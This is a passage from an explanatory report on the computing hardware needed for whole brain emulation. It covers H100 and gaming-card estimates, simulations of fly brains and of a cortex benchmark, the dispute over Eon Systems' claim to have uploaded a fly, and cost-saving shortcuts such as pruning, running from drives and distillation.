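Event-driven simulation may also explain Schons's low estimate of the computation needed per neuron. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons estimates that a neuron and its synapses together need 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. The second model's memory use, about 31 kilobytes per neuron, is within his range. A time-driven version of the model needs 160 million operations a second per neuron, at least 16 times his estimate, but an event-driven version needs about 3.7 million, which is within his range.

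None of this reduces the memory needed. A synapse that receives no spikes for a minute still has a strength and a destination, and the machine must keep both in memory for the next spike. The table shows how many H100s the second model would need under each limit if it ran in real time with 32-bit numbers and one spike per neuron per second.

| H100s needed for | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
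| Memory capacity, either method | 44 | 2,600 | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic, time-driven | 270 | 16,000 | 209,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, time-driven | 12,000 | 690,000 | 9 million |
| Arithmetic, event-driven | 4 | 350 | 4,700 |
| Memory bandwidth, event-driven | 8–23 | 460–1,400 | 6,000–18,000 |

The last row assumes that the chips achieve only 10% to 30% of their peak bandwidth, because a neuron's synapses are scattered across memory and graphics chips fetch scattered data inefficiently. An owner who accepts a slower emulation needs fewer chips in every row except the first.

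Event-driven software for graphics chips is still uncommon, but neuromorphic computers, which are designed for spikes, are already event-driven. Intel's Hala Point has over 1.15 billion neurons, sixteen times as many as a mouse, and 128 billion synapses, a little more than half as many as a mouse.

### From FLOP/s to a number of chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, is the most detailed attempt to turn the survey's human estimate into hardware. It concludes that running one human emulation in real time needs computing capacity equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Djbinder used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for many of the rough calculations, and Claude mostly wrote the appendices that contain the derivation, which is explicit enough to check step by step.

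1. The starting point is the second model, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 2.7 petabytes.
2. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles both, to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 5 petabytes.
3. Event-driven simulation divides the arithmetic by about 25. This allows for inefficient graphics chips and for delays in sending spikes between them.
4. Using 16-bit numbers doubles the speed of the chips and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes. Memory shrinks by less than half because the addresses that record where each synapse leads still need 32 bits.
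5. Dividing 3.5 petabytes by the 80 gigabytes on an H100 gives about 44,000 chips, which the post rounds to 40,000.
6. Deleting the weakest synapses, known as pruning, reduces the memory to about 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 petabyte in the optimistic one. The post rounds these to 20,000 and 10,000 chips.

The lower three quarters of the range therefore depend entirely on pruning, which, according to the appendix, has not been validated for this kind of model. Even with pruning, 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 chips and 1 petabyte would fill 12,500, somewhat more than the rounded figures.

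The estimate of 40,000 chips is also optimistic because it assumes that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for the variables that control learning, which change in tiny increments. According to the appendix, these variables may need 32 bits, which would raise the memory to about 4.5 petabytes and the number of chips to 56,000.

The appendix mistakenly counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the number of operations and then by dividing by the chip's 16-bit speed. With this corrected, the arithmetic would need about 9,000 chips instead of 5,000. The conclusion does not change, because memory capacity still requires several times more chips than that.

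The appendix has a more serious problem with bandwidth. It estimates that an event-driven emulation with long-term plasticity would move 10 to 15 petabytes a second, and treats this as comfortably within the chips' abilities. But it also assumes that scattered access achieves only 10% to 30% of peak bandwidth. Under these assumptions, the emulation would need at least 12,000 to 36,000 chips at one spike a second, and three times as many at three. Bandwidth could therefore matter as much as capacity.

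It also weakens the post's claim that emulations could run at up to five times the speed of life. That figure is based on the time needed for the neurons' arithmetic. With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. A fivefold speed-up allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication. But the chips' bandwidth for scattered synapse data limits the emulation to one to three times real time, even after moderate pruning.

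Without pruning, the same method gives 44,000 to 56,000 H100s for a human, about 3,300 to 4,200 for a macaque and 57 to 72 for a mouse. The human figure would be nearly six times higher with 10¹⁵ synapses. All these numbers hold only if every synapse is stored in the fast memory attached to the chips. A private owner could keep much of the data in cheaper ordinary memory and accept a slower emulation.

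### Matching a brain is easier than copying one

Some estimates for the human brain are much lower, but the best known are for matching the brain's performance rather than emulating it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. One of his methods gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

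That method starts from the brain's activity. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. He then allowed 1 to 100 operations for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The calculation is much like the one for an event-driven emulation, and the simpler model's 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s falls inside his range.

But Carlsmith's figure is for matching a brain's abilities. A program can match a person's skill at chess or conversation without simulating her neurons or containing her memories. An emulation has to reproduce how her particular brain works, so it cannot substitute a more efficient method. Carlsmith's figure also covers only arithmetic, not memory. About 15 H100s would provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but they hold only 1.2 terabytes, less than a thousandth of what a copy of a human brain would need, even in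 the simpler model.

### What the figures leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues omit long-term plasticity from both models. The most common rule for it is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the neuron sending the signal fires just before the one receiving it, and weakens if the order is reversed. The program needs to apply this rule only when a neuron fires. At 100 operations per spike, it would add about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to a human emulation, or 5% of the event-driven total. The main added requirement is memory, because each synapse needs extra variables to track its recent history. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that these variables would take another 16 bytes per synapse, doubling the total memory.

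Simple timing rules fail to reproduce some effects of rapid firing, so modellers sometimes track the calcium that flows into each synapse instead. Calcium levels change continuously, and updating them 100 times a second would add a manageable 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or so. Updating them 1,000 times a second would make the event-driven total about five times higher. According to the post, even this would leave the number of chips unchanged, because memory capacity would still be the limit. But the post does not count the extra bandwidth. Reading and writing one 4-byte calcium value for every synapse 100 times a second would use the full bandwidth of about 45,000 H100s. Unless software can calculate calcium only when spikes arrive, simulating learning could undo much of what event-driven simulation saves.

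Simulating the chemistry behind these rules directly would take far too much computing power. The post cites a simulation by Bartol and colleagues (2025) of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron's branch where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Running that spine in real time would take more than 800,000 processor cores, if the work could be divided among them. An emulation would have to use simpler rules that summarise the chemistry, and nobody has yet worked out a full set for even one type of neuron.

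Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through brain tissue and change how many neurons respond at once. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computing hardware simulating them would require, but the amount could be small. Tracking ten of these chemicals around every neuron in a human brain, and updating each one 100 times a second with 10 operations, would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well under 1% of the event-driven total. If every synapse also had its own sensitivity to them, storing it at 4 bytes per synapse would take another 0.7 petabytes, the memory of 8,500 H100s.

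Of everything the estimates leave out, glia could add the most to the cost. A human brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, so a simple model that stores a kilobyte per glial cell would add less than 0.1 petabytes. But if glia increased memory at least tenfold, as Sandberg and Bostrom thought, the second model would need at least 27 petabytes, the memory of about 340,000 H100s.

Modelling neurons in more detail would mainly add arithmetic. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, a human brain's neurons would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A time-driven emulation would cost about three times as much as before. An event-driven one would cost almost a hundred times as much and need around 450,000 H100s at 32-bit precision, so arithmetic would again be the limit. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that only experiments can show which of these details matter. They propose starting with worms,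 larval zebrafish and fruit flies, whose brains are small enough to map and record in much greater detail than any mammal's.

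## What have personal computers already simulated?

An ordinary desktop computer can run a model of every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, though several times slower than real time. One gaming graphics card can run a model of a square millimetre of mammalian cortex nearly four times faster than real time. The table lists the main models that have run on hardware a private person could own. All of them use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses of fixed strength.

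| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | about 140,000 | about 50 million | ordinary processor | 4.4–14 | 164 experimental predictions |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons | one reconfigurable chip | 0.87 | the same model in software |
| 1 mm² of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.27 | activity in a reference simulation |
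| Parts of a macaque's visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Titan RTX card | far above 1 | general patterns of resting activity |

### Worms and flies

The table omits the worm *C. elegans* because simulating it takes so little computing power. Even with five-compartment neurons, a worm model would need about 1.5 billion FLOP/s, which any modern phone can supply. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but even with enough computing power available, worm models still reproduce only particular behaviours. A recent model by Zhao and colleagues links a nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one "specific behavioral regime", not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

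Flies are the largest animals for which a whole-brain model uses real wiring. The 2024 fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues made predictions that mostly matched experiments. It uses the same equation for every neuron, and the connectome determines which neurons connect and how strongly. To run an experiment, a user makes some sensory neurons fire, such as those that detect sugar, and records which other neurons respond.

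Shiu's team took nearly all the model's constants from earlier fly models and recordings. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), they adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, so that tasting sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Changing that number by 30% made little difference. A model with one adjustable number is unlikely to fit data by accident, so its success is good evidence that wiring explains much of how flies feed and groom, though it is not evidence about untested behaviours.

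The simulation's speed depends on how many neurons are active. An ordinary processor takes between 4.4 and 14 seconds to simulate one second of the fly brain's activity. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same brain onto 12 of Intel's neuromorphic chips, which took between 0.054 and 5.8 seconds.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, on a single low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average, but 108 under constant bright light in the simulated eyes. Memory was the main bottleneck even at this scale. The neurons' changing states needed 6.83 million bits, and the chip had only 6.27 million bits of fast memory. Ye made the states fit by compressing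 each neuron's from 41 bits to 24. Average firing rates barely changed, but only 42% of individual spikes exactly matched those in the uncompressed version.

Ye tested the chip with images of handwritten digits. A program trained to read the network's activity identified 87% of the digits correctly, with or without the compression. This shows that the chip reproduces the software model, but it doesn't show that either one behaves like a fly.

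The *Sensorimotor behavior* model also includes a female fly's nerve cord and uses Shiu's constants without retuning them. Although its connectome was measured, it has gaps in places that matter. Kenyon cells, which flies use to remember smells, have about 37 outgoing links each, compared with about 200 in an earlier connectome, and the model does not correct for this.

People outside laboratories can start using a connectome within days of its release. Google and its partners announced the complete male fly connectome on 3 September 2026, and by the following Monday software engineers were training it to play the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A network trained to play Doom no longer models how the fly behaved, but this quick uptake suggests that a published mouse connectome would spread quickly too.

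### Did anyone upload a fly?

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had "uploaded" a fly, and the posts drew millions of views. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Virtual sugar or dust touches the body and activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
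2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. A few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, set the fly's speed and direction or start grooming and feeding.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into movements of a body with 87 joints. After 15 milliseconds, the cycle repeats.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body does most of the work. The controllers already know how to walk and groom, so the brain model only switches these routines on and off, and even random signals could produce something that looks like a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raises other questions that neuroscientists asked, including how the brain could control a body without a nerve cord, and whether the model showed the activity that real flies use to keep track of their heading. One critic was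 an adviser to Eon. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that he had told the company not to declare an upload without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex Magazine's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

The critics are right about the video, and Eon Systems concedes most of their points. Its team used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a fly, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual activity is "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The feeding and grooming circuits had already worked in Shiu's model without a body, so the video added little evidence that the brain model is accurate.

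The brain model itself comes fairly close to the "minimal brain emulation" standard. It has real wiring, nearly all the neurons and millisecond timing, but it lacks diverse cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists estimate a full fly emulation is three to eight years away.

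### A square millimetre of cortex

Most of the evidence about how fast mammalian brain simulations run comes from one small model. In 2014, Potjans and Diesmann modelled the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, using data from rats and cats. Their model has about 77,000 neurons, each with about 3,900 synapses, which is a realistic number. Research teams began competing to run it faster, and it became the field's standard benchmark. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results.

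Machines running the model are compared by real-time factor and by energy per synaptic event, which is the electricity used during a run divided by the number of synaptic events. Ten simulated seconds produce about 2.47 million spikes, an average of 3.2 per neuron per second, and about 9.6 billion synaptic events.

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
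| 2018 | 12 servers | 2.465 | 9.941 |
| 2018 | Tesla V100 (data-centre card) | 1.838 | 0.47 |
| 2021 | RTX 2080 Ti (gaming card) | 1.055 | 0.25 |
| 2021 | Titan RTX (high-end desktop card) | 0.7 | not measured |
| 2023 | RTX 4090 (gaming card), NEST GPU software | 0.386 | 0.104 |
| 2023 | RTX 4090, GeNN software | 0.272 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 0.013 (chips only) |

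An RTX 4090 runs the model 3.9 times as fast as an RTX 2080 Ti did and uses less than a third of the energy per synaptic event. Nvidia released the two cards about four years apart, so speed doubled roughly every two years. Better software accounts for part of the speedup. On the same RTX 4090, GeNN was 1.4 times as fast as NEST GPU, and Senk and colleagues could not separate the contributions of hardware and software. Brains are still far more efficient. The review cites estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event, and the gaming card uses between 100,000 and 4 million times as much.

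Graphics cards cannot keep getting faster at this benchmark indefinitely. GeNN starts four separate tasks on the card for every 0.1 milliseconds of model time, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Even if the calculations took no time, the real-time factor could not fall much below 0.1.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record, 22.7 times faster than real time, using chips that keep all their data right next to the processing cores. This makes access very fast but limits how much data each chip can hold, so it took four chips just to hold the model's 300 million synapses. At that rate, a mouse brain with 2 × 10¹¹ synapses would need about 2,700 chips.

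### From one graphics card to a supercomputer

Knight and Nowotny (2021) fitted a much larger model onto one Titan RTX graphics card. It represents each of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex with a one-square-millimetre patch, and has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than one byte per synapse, so the program regenerates the wiring as needed instead of storing it. The model runs far slower than real time on every system that Senk and colleagues discuss, and it has less than a thousandth of the neurons in a macaque's brain.

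Institutions have run much more demanding models. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had 26 billion synapses, only slightly more than the macaque model, but each of its neurons had many compartments, and it covered 86 connected brain regions, according to the Allen Institute. It used 145,728 of the supercomputer's 158,976 nodes, while the macaque model ran on one desktop card, which shows how much more computing power detailed neurons can require.

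Computers can already simulate networks larger than a mouse brain if the neurons are simple. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 data-centre GPUs. That is three times as many neurons as a mouse has, and more synapses than even the high estimates for a mouse. But the network had only two types of neuron, wired at random, so it did not have the structure of a brain.

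Lu and colleagues' human-scale Fudan model had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran 120 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used 18,432 nodes and needed at least 4,608, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

The simulations on Fugaku and LineShine used very little of the machines' arithmetic power. Feng and colleagues report 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for their own run (about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak) and an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse cortex (at most 2%). This supports the view that moving data, not arithmetic, limits large brain models.

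### How many gaming cards would a mouse need?

The benchmark produces 9.6 × 10⁸ synaptic events per second of model time, and an RTX 4090 processes them in 0.272 seconds, a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁹ events a second. By simple extrapolation, a mouse brain with 2 × 10¹¹ synapses and neurons that fire once a second on average would need about 60 cards to run in real time. A human brain with 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses and the same firing rate would need about 50,000.

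These numbers are optimistic. The table compares them with three other ways of scaling up the same kind of simple model.

| RTX 4090s needed, if the limit is | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, at 1 spike a second | 57 | 3,700 | 48,000 |
| Synaptic events, at the benchmark's 3.2 spikes a second | 180 | 12,000 | 150,000 |
| Number of neurons, at the benchmark's speed | 250 | 23,000 | 300,000 |
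| Memory | 180–210 | 12,000–14,000 | 150,000–180,000 |

The first row's estimate is based only on the number of synaptic events, but a card must also update every neuron at every time step, whether or not the neuron fires. At the benchmark's speed, one card can update about 283,000 neurons in real time, so a mouse's 70 million would require about 250 cards. The true processing requirement probably lies between the figures in the first and third rows.

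A simulation needs a minimum amount of memory, however long the user is willing to wait. For the macaque model, Golosio and colleagues needed at least eight GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, or about 21 bytes per synapse. In their largest runs, they allowed about 25 bytes per synapse. At those rates, an RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes would hold only about a billion synapses, and a mouse's synapses would need at least 4 terabytes.

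Splitting a brain simulation across many cards also slows it down, because the cards must keep exchanging spikes. Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model on 32 V100s, which took 15 seconds to simulate one second. The model has about 80 times as many synapses as the benchmark, which a single V100 ran in 1.838 seconds per simulated second. If dividing the work had added no delay, the 32 cards should have taken about 4.6 seconds. Different software and firing rates may explain some of the threefold gap. Schöfmann and colleagues saw a similar slowdown within a single model, which fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real-time speed when they doubled the number of chips from four to eight.

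Private owners would have a harder time than these laboratories, whose machines had fast links between chips. Sixty gaming cards would probably be spread across a dozen or more PCs connected by an ordinary network.

A larger network on each card would, however, need less time per neuron. In the benchmark, starting tasks takes up over a third of each time step on an RTX 4090, and a larger network would spread that fixed overhead over more neurons. The gain is limited because a network about four times the benchmark's size would fill the card's memory.

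### Why size is not fidelity

Anyone can make a network bigger by adding neurons and connecting them at random. Ye lists a 2018 simulator that ran between 20 million and 2.6 billion neurons in real time on a single FPGA. It used a pattern of connections instead of storing each one. At its largest, the simulated network had many times more neurons than a mouse brain, but it contained no data on how any animal's brain is wired.

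Even the standard benchmark is a weak test of how faithful a simulation is. Researchers check a run by comparing its firing rates, the regularity of its spikes and the correlations between neurons with those of a reference simulation. In one study that Senk and colleagues discuss, the correlations stayed the same when the synapse strengths within each group of neurons were replaced with their average. A simulation could therefore pass even if it had lost the differences between synapses that are thought to store memories.

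The human-scale models have the same weakness. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Fudan software does not store information about individual synapses. CerebroSim draws its connections at random, guided by brain scans, and regenerates them as it runs. To illustrate the results, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 of the 86 billion neurons in a healthy version and an epileptic one. The healthy version looked steadier, as expected, but many incorrect models could produce the same difference.

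None of these large models learns. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because there is too little biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. Senk and colleagues write that long-term plasticity remains out of reach in models larger than the benchmark, partly because it takes hours or days. Even an RTX 4090 needs six and a half hours to simulate one day of the benchmark without learning.

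Behavioural testing is also rare. Researchers have compared the fly model most directly with experiments, and the human-scale models have about 600,000 times as many neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten aspects of realism, no model did well on all ten, and some aspects were missing from every model.

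## Which shortcuts could lower the cost?

Private owners gain most from shortcuts that shrink the data or let them keep it in cheaper storage. With five-compartment neurons, a mouse emulation needs about 3.5 terabytes of memory and a human emulation about 2.7 petabytes, while a gaming card holds 24 gigabytes. Reducing the arithmetic helps less, because with event-driven simulation, about four H100s can already do the arithmetic for a mouse.

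### Running slowly from a drive

Running an emulation slowly reduces the required FLOP/s but not the memory. It doesn't reduce fidelity, because the program performs the same steps in the same order. However, the emulation can only interact with a body and surroundings that run equally slowly. A solid-state drive can store the synapses cheaply, but a fast consumer drive reads roughly 10 gigabytes a second, about 300 times slower than an H100's memory.

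The simplest method is to read the whole state in repeated passes, advancing every synapse by a short interval each time. One pass over a mouse's 3.5 terabytes takes 350 seconds. If each pass covers a millisecond of brain time, simulating one second takes four days.

An event-driven program can do much better because it reads a neuron's outgoing synapses only when that neuron fires. For an average mouse neuron, these synapses take up about 50 kilobytes, and the drive can read them at nearly full speed if they are stored side by side. At one spike per neuron per second, the program reads each synapse once per second of brain time.

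| State on solid-state drives | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the state | 3.5 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| Real-time factor, one full pass per millisecond, 10 gigabytes a second | 350,000 | 270 million |
| Real-time factor, reading only after spikes, 10 gigabytes a second | 350 | 270,000 |
| Real-time factor, reading only after spikes, from many drives at once | 90 (4 drives) | 800 (340 drives of 8 terabytes) |

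At 350 times slower than real time, a minute of a mouse's life takes nearly six hours and a day takes almost a year. The neurons' own voltages and channel gates take up only about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card, and the card could do the arithmetic for each second of brain time in a few seconds. Ordinary server memory would be faster than a drive and, at 500 gigabytes a second, would cut the slowdown to about 7 times. Each node of the LineShine supercomputer already combines 64 gigabytes of fast memory with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory in this way, according to Feng and colleagues.

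These figures are calculated, not measured. The large simulations described earlier all kept their synapses in memory or regenerated them. The calculation assumes that synapse strengths stay fixed, so the program never writes to the drive. The program can work out short-term changes in strength from the sending neuron's recent spikes, but it would have to save long-term changes. Manufacturers typically rate consumer drives for around 600 complete overwrites. If learning changed every synapse once per second of brain time, a full drive would reach that limit after ten minutes of the animal's life. The software would therefore have to collect changes in memory and write them to the drive only occasionally.

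### Wiring from a random-number rule

Some programs regenerate synapses each time they are needed instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program computes a seed, or starting number, from that neuron's identity. A pseudo-random number generator uses the seed to produce a list of target neurons, with the strength and delay of each connection. The program then delivers the spike and discards the list. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the list is identical the next time the neuron fires. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) traces the idea back to at least 2008.

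In a test on 144 nodes, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 21.8% of their baseline, with a negligible effect on running time. The same technique allowed the macaque model to fit on one desktop graphics card.

Generating connections from a random seed works for those models because their builders knew only statistics about the real wiring, such as the probability that one type of neuron connects to another, and any random network with the right statistics served equally well. Emulating a particular mouse requires that mouse's own wiring. A 64-bit seed can select about 2 × 10¹⁹ different networks, but listing the connections of one mouse brain takes trillions of bits, so the chance that any seed reproduces them is effectively zero. A program could shorten the list by using regularities, such as neurons' tendency to connect to nearby targets, but it would still have to store whatever is peculiar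 to the animal, including what the animal has learned. A mouse-like brain with random wiring would also fail the "minimal brain emulation" standard, which requires an accurate connectome.

The method doesn't work even for a generic brain if its synapses learn, because a synapse that has changed no longer matches what the seed produces. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) compared programs, some of which used twice as much memory as others to record where each synapse leads. The less compact programs could fit only half as large a network when synapses were fixed, but the difference was negligible when synapses learned, because their changing values filled most of the memory.

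Feng and colleagues also tested a form of compression that keeps the real synapses. It drops the index entries for neurons that have no targets on a given processor, and it reduced memory use to 65% of the baseline. A private owner running a mouse brain on a dozen PCs would save less memory, because almost every neuron would have targets on every machine, leaving few empty entries to remove.

### Fewer bits and fewer synapses

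Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the memory per synapse from 16 bytes to about 10, rather than 8, because the address of the target neuron still takes 4. A mouse emulation would then need 2.2 terabytes and a human one 1.7 petabytes. Going down to 8 bits would save only another 3 bytes per synapse.

A 16-bit number is accurate to about three decimal digits. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's proposed standard, that is acceptable if the rounding errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The evidence so far comes from simple models such as Ye's compressed fly model, which largely preserved firing rates but not exact spikes.

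Rounding is a bigger problem for learning. Near 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a synapse that should strengthen by 0.0001 at a time would never change. One remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. Another is to keep the learning variables at 32 bits and give up part of the saving.

Pruning deletes the weakest synapses. Brains have many weak synapses and a few strong ones, so deleting the weakest 50% to 90% might change little while cutting memory by a factor of 2 to 10. The lower H100 estimates for a human emulation depend on pruning, which is still untested.

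Pruning is much riskier at the high end of that range than at the low end. Suppose that synapse strengths follow a lognormal curve, a common description of such uneven data, and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The weakest half of the synapses then supplies 16% of a neuron's total input, but the weakest 90% supplies 61%. A program could strengthen the remaining synapses to keep the total constant, but each neuron would then receive fewer, stronger inputs, which would change the timing of its spikes. Deleted synapses also cannot grow stronger later, so pruning removes some of the brain's capacity to learn.

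To find out how much a brain model can be pruned, researchers could prune the fly model step by step and check when it stops predicting feeding and grooming. An ordinary computer could run this test today. The standard cortex benchmark could not answer the question, because it is insensitive to differences between individual synapses.

### Networks that stand in for neurons

If emulations need neurons with hundreds of compartments, the amount of arithmetic again becomes the main obstacle. One could reduce it by training a small artificial neural network to imitate the detailed neuron, then running the network instead. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one rat cortical neuron well.

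In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) released networks trained on 24 such models, 12 of rat neurons and 12 of human ones. Each network receives the neuron's synaptic input and predicts its voltage and spikes. The score is the probability that the network rates a moment with a spike as more likely to contain one than a moment without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Three-layer networks scored 0.996 to 0.998 on rat neurons and 0.993 to 0.996 on human ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes the lower human scores to human neurons' larger and more complex branches, and to receptors that respond more steeply to combined input.

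Those scores are less impressive than they sound because the test neurons fire once a second on average, so silent milliseconds outnumber spikes by about a thousand to one. At a score of 0.993, about seven silent milliseconds in every second receive a higher spike rating than a typical real spike. In a brain-sized model, such errors would spread from neuron to neuron.

These networks don't save computing either. Aizenbud and colleagues built them to measure a neuron's complexity by how hard it is to imitate. Each network has about 15 million weights, which take up 59 megabytes. If a program used every weight once per millisecond, one neuron would need 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, over 80 times as much as a neuron with 500 compartments. Skipping silent inputs would reduce this considerably. But giving each of a mouse's neurons its own network would take 4 petabytes, more than a thousand times the memory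 of the original emulation.

Sharing one network among many neurons solves the memory problem. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. To imitate a particular cell, the network takes as input a short list of that cell's measurements, such as how often it fires in response to a standard current. On a workstation with an RTX 4090, the conventional solver took about ten hours to produce 10,000 voltage traces. The network took about ten seconds, which was 3,640 times as fast.

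The shortcut was fairly accurate. Its spike counts differed from the detailed model's by 12% to 19%, while the detailed model's counts differed from recordings of real cells by 35% to 50%. In this case, the shortcut caused less error than the biology missing from the detailed model.

The speed-up is less useful for a whole brain than it looks. Part of it comes from comparing a solver that handled one trace at a time with a network running on a graphics card. If each trace covers about a second, the card could run about 1,000 neurons in real time, and a mouse brain would need about 70,000 cards. The tests also injected a steady current into single cells. In a brain, input arrives at thousands of synapses along a neuron's branches, and the main reason to model the branches in detail is to capture how they combine that input. The network also computes a whole trace at once, so it needs to have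 all the input in advance. In a brain, a neuron's input depends on what other neurons have just done.

A more modest approach keeps the step-by-step equations but simplifies the neuron. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron with a single compartment and a small network that supplies the current its branches would have provided, which runs up to 10 times faster. For a human brain with 500 compartments per neuron, a tenfold speedup would reduce the number of H100s needed for arithmetic from 450,000 to 45,000, close to the 34,000 that memory requires anyway. But this extrapolates from one cell, and such simplified neurons have yet to be connected into circuits. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026), which also models the natural variation in a neuron's responses, lists interacting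 populations as future work.

### Distilling a whole emulation

The same idea could apply to an entire brain. Developers would run the full emulation, record what it does in many situations, and train a cheaper network to reproduce that behavior. AI developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of large models.

Nobody knows how much distilling an emulation would save, because no mammalian emulation exists. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain's abilities. That is about 1/300 of the event-driven requirement, which suggests that distillation could reduce the computation needed, but his estimate does not include a particular person's memories.

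Those memories are hard to extract from behaviour. Speech carries a few tens of bits a second, so a year of non-stop conversation would yield less than 200 megabytes of training data. Recording the emulation's spikes could yield up to about 10¹² bits a second. Even so, learning how a person changes over months might require running the full emulation for months of simulated time. Only someone who could afford the full emulation could make the cheap version, though copies could then spread widely.

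The choice of shortcut also affects what the owner would have. A network trained only on a brain's outputs would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. Stand-in neurons replace the inside of each cell but keep the real wiring between cells, so the model still reproduces the brain's causal structure at the level of neurons. A brain distilled region by region would fall somewhere between the two.

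Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposed "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's, regardless of how it works internally. A distilled mouse might pass, but it is harder to say whether it could suffer. Someone who judges suffering by behaviour has as much reason to worry about a distilled mouse as an emulated one, while someone who thinks suffering depends on how a brain works internally has less reason to worry about the distilled mouse.

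### Chips built for spikes

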